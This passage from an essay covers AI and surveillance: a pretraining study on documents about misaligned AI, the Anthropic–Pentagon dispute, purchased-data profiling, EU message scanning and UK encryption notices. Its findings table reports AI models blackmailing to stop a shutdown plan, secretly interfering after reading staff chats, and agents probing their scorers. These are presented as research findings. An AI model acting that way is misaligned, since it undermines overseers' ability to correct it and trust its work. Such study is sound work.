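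Another worry is that writing about misaligned AI might make AI more misaligned. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. One question was whether a model designing its successor would make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. For some questions, the researchers had added synthetic documents about similar situations to the training data. They added none for the others, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

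| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned answers, topics with added documents | Misaligned answers, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The study measures what a model tends to choose. It doesn't test whether a model that has read a particular plan for correcting it can use the plan to escape correction, so it has no direct bearing on secrecy. If anything, its results support publishing more, since adding accounts of well-behaved AI helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The harm from the documents about misaligned AI was also small and didn't carry over to other topics. After the usual further training to make models safe and helpful, the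 model trained on those documents gave fewer misaligned answers than the one trained on ordinary web text.

Secrecy also makes it harder to fix safeguards, because outside researchers can't find mistakes in plans they can't read. A reasonable compromise is for developers to publish how they test models and what they do with the results, but keep the timing and the actual questions private, as schools do with exam questions.

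### Capability, tendency and analogy

What a model tends to do, regularly and without much pushing, matters more for deciding how much secrecy correctors need than what it is capable of doing when the situation pushes it to. Tendencies are also harder to establish than capabilities.

| Finding | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Models found a shutdown plan in email and used blackmail against it | Capability |
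| Blackmail rates in 2026 ran from 0% to 99% | A tendency in one contrived scenario, which differs greatly between developers |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro read the staff chat and interfered secretly | Capability, and a tendency in one fictional setting |
| Claude Mythos Preview changed its labels when it knew the plan | A tendency on subjects Claude models care about |
| OpenAI's agents sought information about their scorer | A tendency among real agents during one week of hacking exercises |
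| Small models gave more or fewer misaligned answers depending on their training text | A tendency in answers to written questions, with no test of secrecy |
| Midnight Blizzard and Scattered Spider read their victims' messages | Analogy |

None of these findings shows an AI system outside a test reading its correctors' messages to avoid correction. The cases of human intruders show how useful those messages would be to a system trying to avoid correction, but not whether any system is trying to. An out-of-band channel is still worth having now, because it costs little and a company needs one against human intruders anyway.

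## Anthropic, the Pentagon and AI analysis of Americans' data

Ana and Ben can keep an AI agent off their phone call, but their phones still produce records of where they went and which apps they opened. In the United States, companies sell records like these, including to government agencies. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, partly over whether the military could use an AI model to analyse such records.

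### "All lawful uses"

Most of the undisputed facts are in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two cases Anthropic brought. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

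In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording by email for three months. Meanwhile, on 9 January 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. Yank-Jacobs cites reporting in The Atlantic that the Pentagon wanted Claude to analyse data that could include Americans' movements, card payments and Google searches.

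Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have implied the company was essential to national security, not a threat to it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

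The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael sent Amodei what appears to have been updated contract language, and wrote that "we are very close here".

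### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the two designations. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The private negotiations had stayed respectful, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers.

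On 3 September Michael posted that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a point, because Lin's ruling didn't cover the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had refused in April to suspend that designation. On 25 September a panel of the court upheld it two to one.

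| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

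The appeals court read the 2018 act broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains each new version of Claude to refuse some requests, and the majority thought that was enough to meet the definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the act was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor who openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, unsurprisingly agrees with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its worry is still reasonable, since many suppliers enforce limits on how customers may use their products.

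The two courts also disagreed about motive, perhaps partly because they were judging different measures. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which a refusal to sign a contract could explain. Lin also had to consider the ban on all business with military contractors, and posts in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and Trump called it "woke". The ban and the posts are much harder to explain by a disagreement over contract terms.

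On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's ruling was still in effect in late September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* had expected the government to appeal.

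Neither court decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse Americans' data. Lin's ruling was about retaliation, and she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight other suppliers. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the Pentagon can use another company's model for anything the law allows.

A court would rule on the surveillance itself only if somebody could show that it had affected them. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights workers couldn't challenge government surveillance because they couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their calls abroad. A person whom a model has profiled from purchased records would have the same difficulty.

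### From purchased records to a profile

The Pentagon's chief technology officer has said that no extra restriction is needed, because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. As Just Security explains, that claim depends on what counts as surveillance. The government doesn't count records that it buys, or Americans' messages that it collects without a warrant through foreign intelligence programs. The best known of these programs, which Congress created in 2008 to collect the messages of foreigners abroad, can also collect messages that Americans send to those foreigners.

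In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The database includes some people's browsing history and the contents of some of their messages.

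The government would need a warrant for some of this data if it demanded the records instead of buying them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for the government to make a phone company hand over seven days of a person's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended the requirement to shorter periods. Agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant to buy records because the requirement applies only when they compel a company to produce them.

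Suppose an agency wants to know who was at a protest outside an immigration office. It could proceed as follows.

1. It buys location records for the area. Each record has a device number, a time and a place, but no name.
2. Ordinary software lists the phones that were outside the office, then finds where each one spends its nights and working days. Few phones share both places. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million phone users. A register of addresses then supplies the name.
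3. A language model adds what the person has written, including anonymous posts that it can link to her, and infers her politics or religion even if she never mentions them. Older tools mostly joined records that shared a name or a phone number.
4. To map the group, software looks for phones that keep turning up in the same place on the same evenings. The model reads any messages and posts the agency has, and works out who leads the group.
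5. An analyst asks in plain English who is likely to organize the next protest, and the agency decides what to do about the answer.

Agencies could do much of this before language models existed. The model helps mainly with the third and fourth steps, and having it read the whole internet traffic database wouldn't be very expensive. If each record came to 50 tokens, reading a day's 100 billion records would cost $500,000 at Claude Haiku 5.5's public price. If ordinary software first selected one record in a thousand, the cost would fall to $500.

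American law regulates how an agency gets the records much more than what it works out from them.

| Step | Main legal limit |
|---|---|
| Making a company hand over location history | A warrant |
| Buying the same data | No warrant, on the agencies' reading of the law |
| Collecting Americans' messages to foreign targets | No individual warrant, but rules on handling the messages |
| Linking records to a name | Mostly the agency's own rules |
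| Inferring beliefs, or mapping a group | Mostly the agency's own rules; the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts files on how Americans use their right to free speech, with an exception for law enforcement |
| Acting on the result | Constitutional rights to free speech and due process, if the person learns what happened |

The agencies' own rules give them a lot of discretion. Under a 2024 framework for purchased data, each agency decides whether a dataset contains enough information about Americans to need extra protection. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security with one that directs agencies to respect civil liberties but gives no details. More detailed policy was due in September.

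These searches can also serve good purposes. If a foreign intelligence service were recruiting soldiers near a base, an analyst could find its agents by looking for phones that are repeatedly near soldiers' phones. An ordinary warrant would be hard to get because the analyst doesn't yet have a suspect, so a complete ban on buying the data would make such agents harder to find. But an analyst could search for protest organizers using the same records and almost the same query.

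The army has misused this kind of power before. During the Vietnam War, it used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights, antiwar and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. With a language model, a much smaller staff could keep files on far more people, and fewer employees would know and be able to object.

Some of the files would be wrong. A phone outside the immigration office might belong to a reporter, or to someone who lives across the street. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. An analyst might notice a mistake, but people tend to trust a computer's output. An analyst who fears blame for missing a threat also has a reason to pass on a doubtful name.

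### Who sets the limit

The government's main argument is that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. The D.C. Circuit agreed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Michael told Lin's court that in December 2025 Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company for permission whenever it needed an exception. He understandably disliked this, since nobody elected Amodei and an officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to wait for a company's permission.

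The argument is weaker for domestic surveillance, which rarely has to start within minutes. Few cases reach a court, so the executive's lawyers also largely decide what is lawful. If a government wanted to use purchased data against its opponents, the officials interpreting the law would work for the people those opponents hoped to remove from power.

Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". The steps above support this, since the law barely covers analysis, the part AI has made easy.

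Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance would not have been a strong safeguard. Lin found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. If an agency had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have found out only if someone inside the agency had told it. That person would have needed colleagues to confirm the story, and they would have been communicating on systems the agency could search. Claude's training might have led it to refuse some requests without any informant, but the D.C. Circuit counted such refusals, among other things, against the company.

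OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge*. Its first published terms ruled out unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to existing laws and executive orders. Agencies think these laws and orders already let them buy data, so critics doubted the terms would stop much. In early March, Altman said OpenAI would amend the agreement. The new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberately tracking them with personal data bought from companies.

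On paper, the amendment addressed much of the problem. It left room for unintentional surveillance, which may be hard to tell from the intentional kind. An analyst who asks a model for everyone in contact with a foreign group may get a list that includes thousands of Americans without intending to track any of them. Citizen Lab's *OpenAI Blurs Its Mass Surveillance Red Line With New Pentagon Contract* (2026) still described the deal as allowing bulk data collection. Wolfie Christl, a researcher at the lab, warned of feeding such data into "opaque and often dysfunctional AI systems".

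Amodei was harsher, telling his employees in an internal memo on 27 February that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his opinion deserves some caution. The Information had published the memo by 4 March, and on 17 March Michael cited it in court as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. A message meant only for colleagues was thus used against the company, and no one needed AI to find it. Lin noted that nothing suggested the government had known about the memo when it designated the company.

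Other critics think that neither a contract nor a company policy can be an adequate safeguard, and their argument is stronger. The Pentagon can renegotiate a contract or change suppliers, as it did, and the people in the purchased records have no say in either and can't enforce the terms. Contracts could still be useful while Congress decides what to do, especially if several companies insisted on the same limits, which is roughly what the Google and OpenAI employees who signed the February letter were asking for.

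In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A similar bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was pending in July 2026. Like Grassley's whistleblower bill, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. A ban on purchases would make the first of the five steps much harder, but an agency could still carry out the other four on messages it had collected as foreign intelligence.

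## The EU regulation on scanning private messages

The American dispute was mostly about what an agency may do with records it already has. European lawmakers have argued for more than four years about an earlier step: whether the companies that carry messages should search them for evidence of child sexual abuse. They are negotiating the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, and some of the software it could allow would interpret the meaning of private conversations. The law isn't aimed at dissenters or at people who work on AI, but similar software could find Ana.

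### Four years of drafts

The European Commission proposed the regulation, which critics call Chat Control, in May 2022. Under the Commission's draft, an authority could issue a detection order forcing a service to search its users' messages for images of child abuse and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Services with end-to-end encryption would have had to comply too, which in practice would have meant client-side scanning.

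The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve the law. They objected to different parts of the draft.

| | Commission, May 2022 | Parliament, November 2023 | Council, 26 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority force a service to scan? | Yes | Yes, with a court order and as a last resort | No |
| Whose messages? | Everyone's on that service | Those of suspects | Everyone's, if the service chooses to scan |
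| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Excluded | No duty to scan them |

The Council's version would still require platforms to assess how abusers might use their services, and would let authorities order platforms to remove or block illegal content (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). Magnus Brunner, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament he was disappointed that scanning had become voluntary, according to Agence Europe.

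Parliament would therefore require companies to scan but limit whom they scan. The Council would let companies search all their users' messages without requiring them to. Each side has a reasonable objection to the other. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes leaked minutes in which the governments doubted that orders against suspects would add much, because the police can already demand a suspect's data. The Council's own lawyers think searching private communication without suspicion is unlawful, and they rejected a compromise text in 2026 for that reason.

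Some companies have scanned messages for years. EU privacy law would normally forbid it, so since 2021 they have relied on a temporary exception. Its current users are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. In March 2026, Parliament rejected, by a single vote, the automated assessment of previously unknown content. The vote count comes from Patrick Breyer, a former member of Parliament who campaigns against the law, in a post that Tsai (2025) quotes in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, a blog entry with later updates. The EU institutions didn't agree on an extension, and the exception lapsed on 3 April.

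In July the EU adopted a replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881. It lets platforms scan chats until April 2028 while work on the permanent law continues (CNA, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026). It doesn't cover end-to-end encrypted chats, which Parliament had voted to exclude two weeks earlier (Euronews, *EU Parliament excludes end-to-end chats from message-scanning regime*, 2026).

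### Known images, new images and grooming

A service finds images that investigators have already seen by comparing digital fingerprints, called hashes. PhotoDNA, the best-known tool for this, shrinks a picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. The hash is the resulting list of numbers. A resized or slightly edited copy produces nearly the same numbers, so the software reports a match when two hashes are close enough. Services mostly use the hash database of NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse, according to *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). Hash matching can't identify pictures that aren't in the database, and it wouldn't flag Ana's message, which contains no picture.

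Databases of known abuse images don't contain new ones, so a service needs a classifier to find them. A classifier is a program that has learned from many examples to tell abusive images from innocent ones. It scores each picture, and the service flags those above a threshold. The classifier has to judge both whether someone is under 18 and whether the picture is sexual, and people can disagree about either. In *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, Wilde (2026) argues that the law should treat known and new images separately because of such differences in how they are detected. She would require a credible plan for testing classifiers before anyone uses them.

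Software detects grooming by analysing the language of a conversation for signs such as an adult asking a child's age, requesting pictures, suggesting a different app or telling the child to keep a secret. Older tools add up points for suspicious phrases, and a language model could catch much of what they miss. When Ana asks Ben to meet her in the evening, a cautious Ben might suggest switching to another app. A good detector would ignore them if it knew they were both adults, but it would have to read their conversation first.

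Classifiers and language analysis therefore threaten private conversation more than hash matching does. They are also easier to redirect. To make a hash matcher find something else, someone has to supply the exact pictures. A language model used to detect adults gaining a child's trust needs only a new instruction to detect employees planning to contact a regulator.

### A million false alarms

Searching for abuse has the same weakness as searching for employees raising an alarm, because both are rare. If 1,000 of a billion messages are abusive, a classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate flags 900 of them and about a million innocent ones, so only one flag in about 1,100 is right. One abusive message in a million is a plausible rate. WhatsApp said in 2020 that it carried about 100 billion messages a day, and NCMEC received 36.2 million reports from all services in 2023, or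 roughly one for every million messages that WhatsApp alone would carry in a year. Reports miss a lot of abuse, so the true share could be several times higher, but the vast majority of flags would still be false.

A provider could improve on this result in several ways.

| Method | Abusive messages flagged | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original classifier | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
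| A stricter threshold, with 50% recall and 0.001% false positives | 500 | 10,000 | 5% |
| Scanning only images, if these are one message in 20 | 900 | 50,000 | 2% |
| The original classifier, plus a reviewer who keeps 95% of the abusive messages and clears 99% of the innocent ones | 855 | 10,000 | 8% |

The stricter threshold misses 400 more abusive messages. The third row assumes that all the abusive messages contain images, so it doesn't apply to grooming.

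A provider can also wait until an account has collected several flags before acting. If each innocent photo has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, someone who sends 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 0.4% chance of five or more. These figures assume that errors occur at random. In practice, parents who send many pictures of a baby in the bath could easily collect five false flags, while most other people collect none.

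Human review is feasible. At ten seconds a message, checking a million flags takes about 2,800 hours, and a second reviewer would check only the flags the first one kept. If the second reviewer were equally accurate and made different mistakes, about 90% of the flags that both kept would be right. This would prevent most wrongful accusations, but it wouldn't restore anyone's privacy, because a stranger would already have looked at a million innocent messages.

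Reviewers may also repeat the software's mistakes. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him to the police. The police cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account after The New York Times asked about it in 2022. The pictures showed what the software had detected, but a reviewer also needed to know why he had taken them, which couldn't be determined from the pictures alone.

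### Measured error rates

The Commission published some accuracy figures with its 2022 proposal, mostly from people who make or use the tools. It put PhotoDNA's false-positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, so a billion messages would probably produce no false matches. Thorn, an American charity that develops detection software, reported that its classifier for new images could reach 99.9% precision while finding 80% of the abusive images in a test set. Microsoft said 88% of the conversations its grooming tool flagged were still suspicious after review.

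Thorn's figure is far better than the one flag in 1,100 above, but the two are compatible if abusive images were far more common in Thorn's test set than in real messages. If half of the test images were abusive, 99.9% precision and 80% recall would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the innocent ones. At those rates, among a billion messages with 1,000 abusive ones, it would find 800 of the abusive messages and wrongly flag about 800,000 others. Microsoft's figure is more useful here because it comes from a working service, although it doesn't show how much grooming the tool missed.

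Police figures cover reports that companies have already filtered. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 52% of them relevant under German criminal law. In Ireland, about 20% of some 4,200 reports in 2020 contained actual abuse material and about 11% were clear false positives, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. Neither country's figures directly measure a classifier's accuracy. The reports also cover public posts, and American companies report some pictures that are legal in Europe.

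Better detection software wouldn't have prevented some mistaken reports. In 2024, specialist prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, declined to open about 2,300 investigations against people who had done nothing wrong. According to Wilde, criminals had hijacked these people's social media accounts and posted abuse material from them. The software had identified the images correctly, but a prosecutor had to read each case to find out that the account holder was innocent. The thirteen prosecutors who do this work also complete about 11,600 investigations against identified suspects, so mistaken reports leave them less time for real ones.

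From 1 February 2027, companies that scan under the temporary rules must publish their error rates and their numbers of hits and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026). If the negotiators keep to their schedule, they will have settled the permanent law before then.

### What child protection stands to lose

Reports from companies give the police leads they would be unlikely to get otherwise. In a private chat between an abuser and a child, the only person who could report the crime may be six years old, or a teenager being blackmailed with a picture. When two abusers exchange images, neither will complain. About half of Germany's reports in 2024 were irrelevant, but the other half covered more than 100,000 possible crimes. A mistaken report takes up some of a prosecutor's time and can badly frighten an innocent person, but a child may be left with an abuser for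 years if no report is made.

Child-protection groups also have good reason to want more than hash matching. Matching stops known images from circulating, which matters greatly to the people in them, and it identifies people who collect such images, some of whom also abuse children. But pictures of a child who has not yet been rescued are usually new, so matching misses them, and grooming happens before there are any pictures. A coalition of child-rights groups therefore wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The methods most likely to find a child in danger are also the least accurate and the most intrusive.

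Encryption removes many of these leads. Before Meta encrypted Messenger chats by default in December 2023, Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that British police would lose 92% of their reports from Messenger and 85% of those from Instagram's direct messages. The agency was campaigning against Meta's plan at the time, so the estimate warrants some caution. Reports to NCMEC did fall afterwards, from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a new practice of bundling related reports, but even after NCMEC adjusted for that, the 2024 total was only 29.2 million incidents. NCMEC attributed part of the remaining drop to Meta's encryption.

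Encrypted services can still find some abuse. WhatsApp made about 1.4 million reports in 2023, using what it can see without reading messages, such as profile pictures and complaints from users. Facebook made 17.8 million that year and Apple made 267. Apple's low number is probably due more to how little it looked for abuse than to encryption.

The temporary rules lapsed in April 2026. In Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026), child-rights groups warned that "Europe is switching its detection of child sexual abuse online off", and more than 245 organisations signed a letter about the lapse. But some large companies, including Google, kept scanning without the exception, as Meister reports, so the lapse does not show what happens when all scanning stops. A fall in reports that spring would understate the effect of a complete stop,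 and a steady number would prove very little.

An earlier gap is better evidence. EU privacy rules first applied to messaging apps in December 2020, and Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU because no exception was ready. NCMEC counted 58% fewer reports from the EU over the next 18 weeks. That is a large effect, but a count of reports can't show how many children the police failed to reach.

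### Searching the phone before encryption

Client-side scanning would, in theory, let companies keep both encryption and detection. When Ana attaches a picture, the app on her phone computes the picture's hash and compares it with a list. This happens before the message is encrypted, so nobody has to break the encryption. If the picture matches, the app alerts the company or blocks the picture. If not, the app encrypts and sends it as usual.

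Fourteen security researchers, including Schneier, rejected this idea in a 2021 paper, *Bugs in Our Pockets*, arguing that it amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. A search on a company's servers covers what people have chosen to send through them, but a program on a phone could in principle search everything stored there. Abusers could also study the program on their own phones and learn how to evade it. More than 500 researchers similarly wrote in a September 2025 letter that detection on the device "inherently undermines the protections that end‑to‑end encryption is designed to guarantee", according to Breyer in *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

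Apple had published the most careful design in August 2021. An account needed about 30 matches before anyone at Apple could look at the pictures. Every hash on the list had to come from at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, so that no single government could add a picture. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outsiders had extracted the hashing software from Apple's phones and produced two different images with the same hash. This did limited damage, since an attacker would need many such images and a reviewer would still see that they were harmless. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, and later said that scanning for one type of content opens the door to bulk surveillance.

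A hash doesn't reveal what the picture shows, so people can't tell a list of hashes of abuse images from one that also covers pictures of protesters holding blank sheets of paper. WeChat already uses hashes to censor political pictures. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2020 that the app compared pictures in private chats with the hashes of banned images and blocked those that matched. The app also analysed pictures that users outside China sent each other, and used them to extend the list. WeChat could do this on its own servers because its chats aren't end-to-end encrypted. Client-side scanning would make the same censorship possible in end-to-end encrypted chats.

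Nobody has shown that an EU government plans to search for political content, but there is some evidence of pressure to look for other crimes. Officials at Europol, the EU's police agency, suggested extending detection beyond child abuse, according to minutes from July 2022 obtained by Balkan Insight. Italy's government worried in November 2025 that even voluntary scanning could spread to other crimes, according to Breyer. In their letter of September 2025, the researchers also raised the "potential for function creep of on-device detection", as quoted by TechRadar.

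Supporters can answer that email providers have scanned messages for spam and viruses for decades without policing their users' politics. This is a fair answer for countries with independent courts, where using the scanners for another purpose would require a new law and a public debate. It is weaker for a messaging app that works in 150 countries, because once the software is on every phone, the company can no longer tell a less scrupulous government that searching messages for other content is impossible.

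The risk to the officials trying to stop their minister's lists depends heavily on which scanning method the phone uses. Hash matching can't analyze text, so it leaves the organizer's chance of getting through five written conversations almost unchanged. A grooming detector that the minister could secretly redirect would expose all five, even if the messages were encrypted. To redirect it, the minister would need the app company's cooperation or control over its updates, so the danger depends on who else can check what the software is set to detect.

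Researchers have also objected to scanning unencrypted messages. In November 2025, a group of them welcomed the Council's decision to drop mandatory detection on devices but warned against voluntary scanning, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. Another letter was published shortly before the ambassadors' meeting in December 2026. *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that 594 scientists and security researchers had signed it by 1 December, and that it says tools for detecting abuse images and grooming can't be relied on. A day later it had more than 650 signatures, and Alvy (2026), in *Más de 650 científicos y expertos en seguridad advierten de los peligros*, quotes a warning of "millions of false alarms". The base-rate arithmetic supports that warning for new images and grooming, but not for known images if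 PhotoDNA's error rate is anywhere near the published one. The stronger objections to hash matching concern who controls the list of hashes.

### The talks before 8 December

By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law, which would also have ruled out client-side scanning. They then turned to unencrypted private messages, where they were much further apart, and a round of talks on 29 September ended without a deal. Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had proposed that companies submit "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards against mistakes. A plan could target parts of a service or, where possible, individual users. The Council worried that targeting only individuals would reduce the number of abuse images found, according to Rudl, and it insisted that the number shouldn't fall.

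A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which anoni.net summarises, records the governments' positions. At least nine wanted to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Spain's representative pointed out that campaigners had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. This strongly supports searching public posts, which the Council's lawyers consider unproblematic, but it has little to do with private chats.

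Parliament's negotiators wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require a judge's permission. If they prevailed, a provider couldn't search Ana's and Ben's chat unless one of them was a suspect. If the nine governments prevailed, a provider could run a grooming detector over the whole conversation unless it was end-to-end encrypted. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, said that any text allowing mass surveillance would fail in court. Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) reports that the Irish presidency was considering bypassing the negotiators and approaching the leaders of Parliament's political groups. The presidency denied having contacted those leaders.

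A leaked Irish proposal dated 27 November brought encryption back into the dispute. According to the German bar association, it would remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warned that companies could then choose to scan messages on users' devices. It wants searches allowed only with concrete suspicion and a judge's approval, and its president told Reuters that mass surveillance doesn't become lawful because companies carry it out voluntarily. The proposal wouldn't force Signal or WhatsApp to scan, but if an encrypted app did add a scanner, users who objected would have to persuade their contacts to switch apps.

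The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. As of 5 December it wasn't publicly clear what they had decided. Reuter wrote on the day of the meeting that a deal was far from certain and that the options now included both permanent voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called it ridiculous to offer Parliament mass surveillance plus extra measures as a compromise. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December. If they fail, companies can keep scanning unencrypted messages under the temporary rules until 3 April 2028, and encrypted chats will stay outside those rules.

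## Police access to encrypted messages: the British order to Apple, EncroChat and Anom

Scanning searches everyone's messages for signs of a crime. Police more often begin with a suspect, and encryption can stop them from reading the suspect's messages even when a judge has approved a warrant. A government can order the company that runs the service to keep a way in, as the British government has ordered Apple to do. Police can also hack suspects' phones, or trick suspects into using a service that the police control. EncroChat and Anom were two brands of encrypted phone popular with drug traffickers. European police hacked EncroChat phones, and the FBI secretly ran Anom.

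### The notice to Apple

Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help when the police or intelligence agencies bring a warrant. The help can include removing encryption the company has applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve it. The act forbids the company to reveal the notice without permission. The police and agencies still need a warrant to read anything. However, one warrant can cover many people in a single investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*.

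In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice the month before. It concerned iCloud, where many people back up their phones. Apple normally holds the keys to these backups and can open them if it receives a warrant. Customers who turn on a setting called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices instead, so Apple can't open their backups for anyone.

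Apple responded by withdrawing the setting in Britain, which removed the option of end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. Apple says it can't turn the setting off for people who already use it, so they will have to do that themselves. As of late November 2026, Apple had not given them a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

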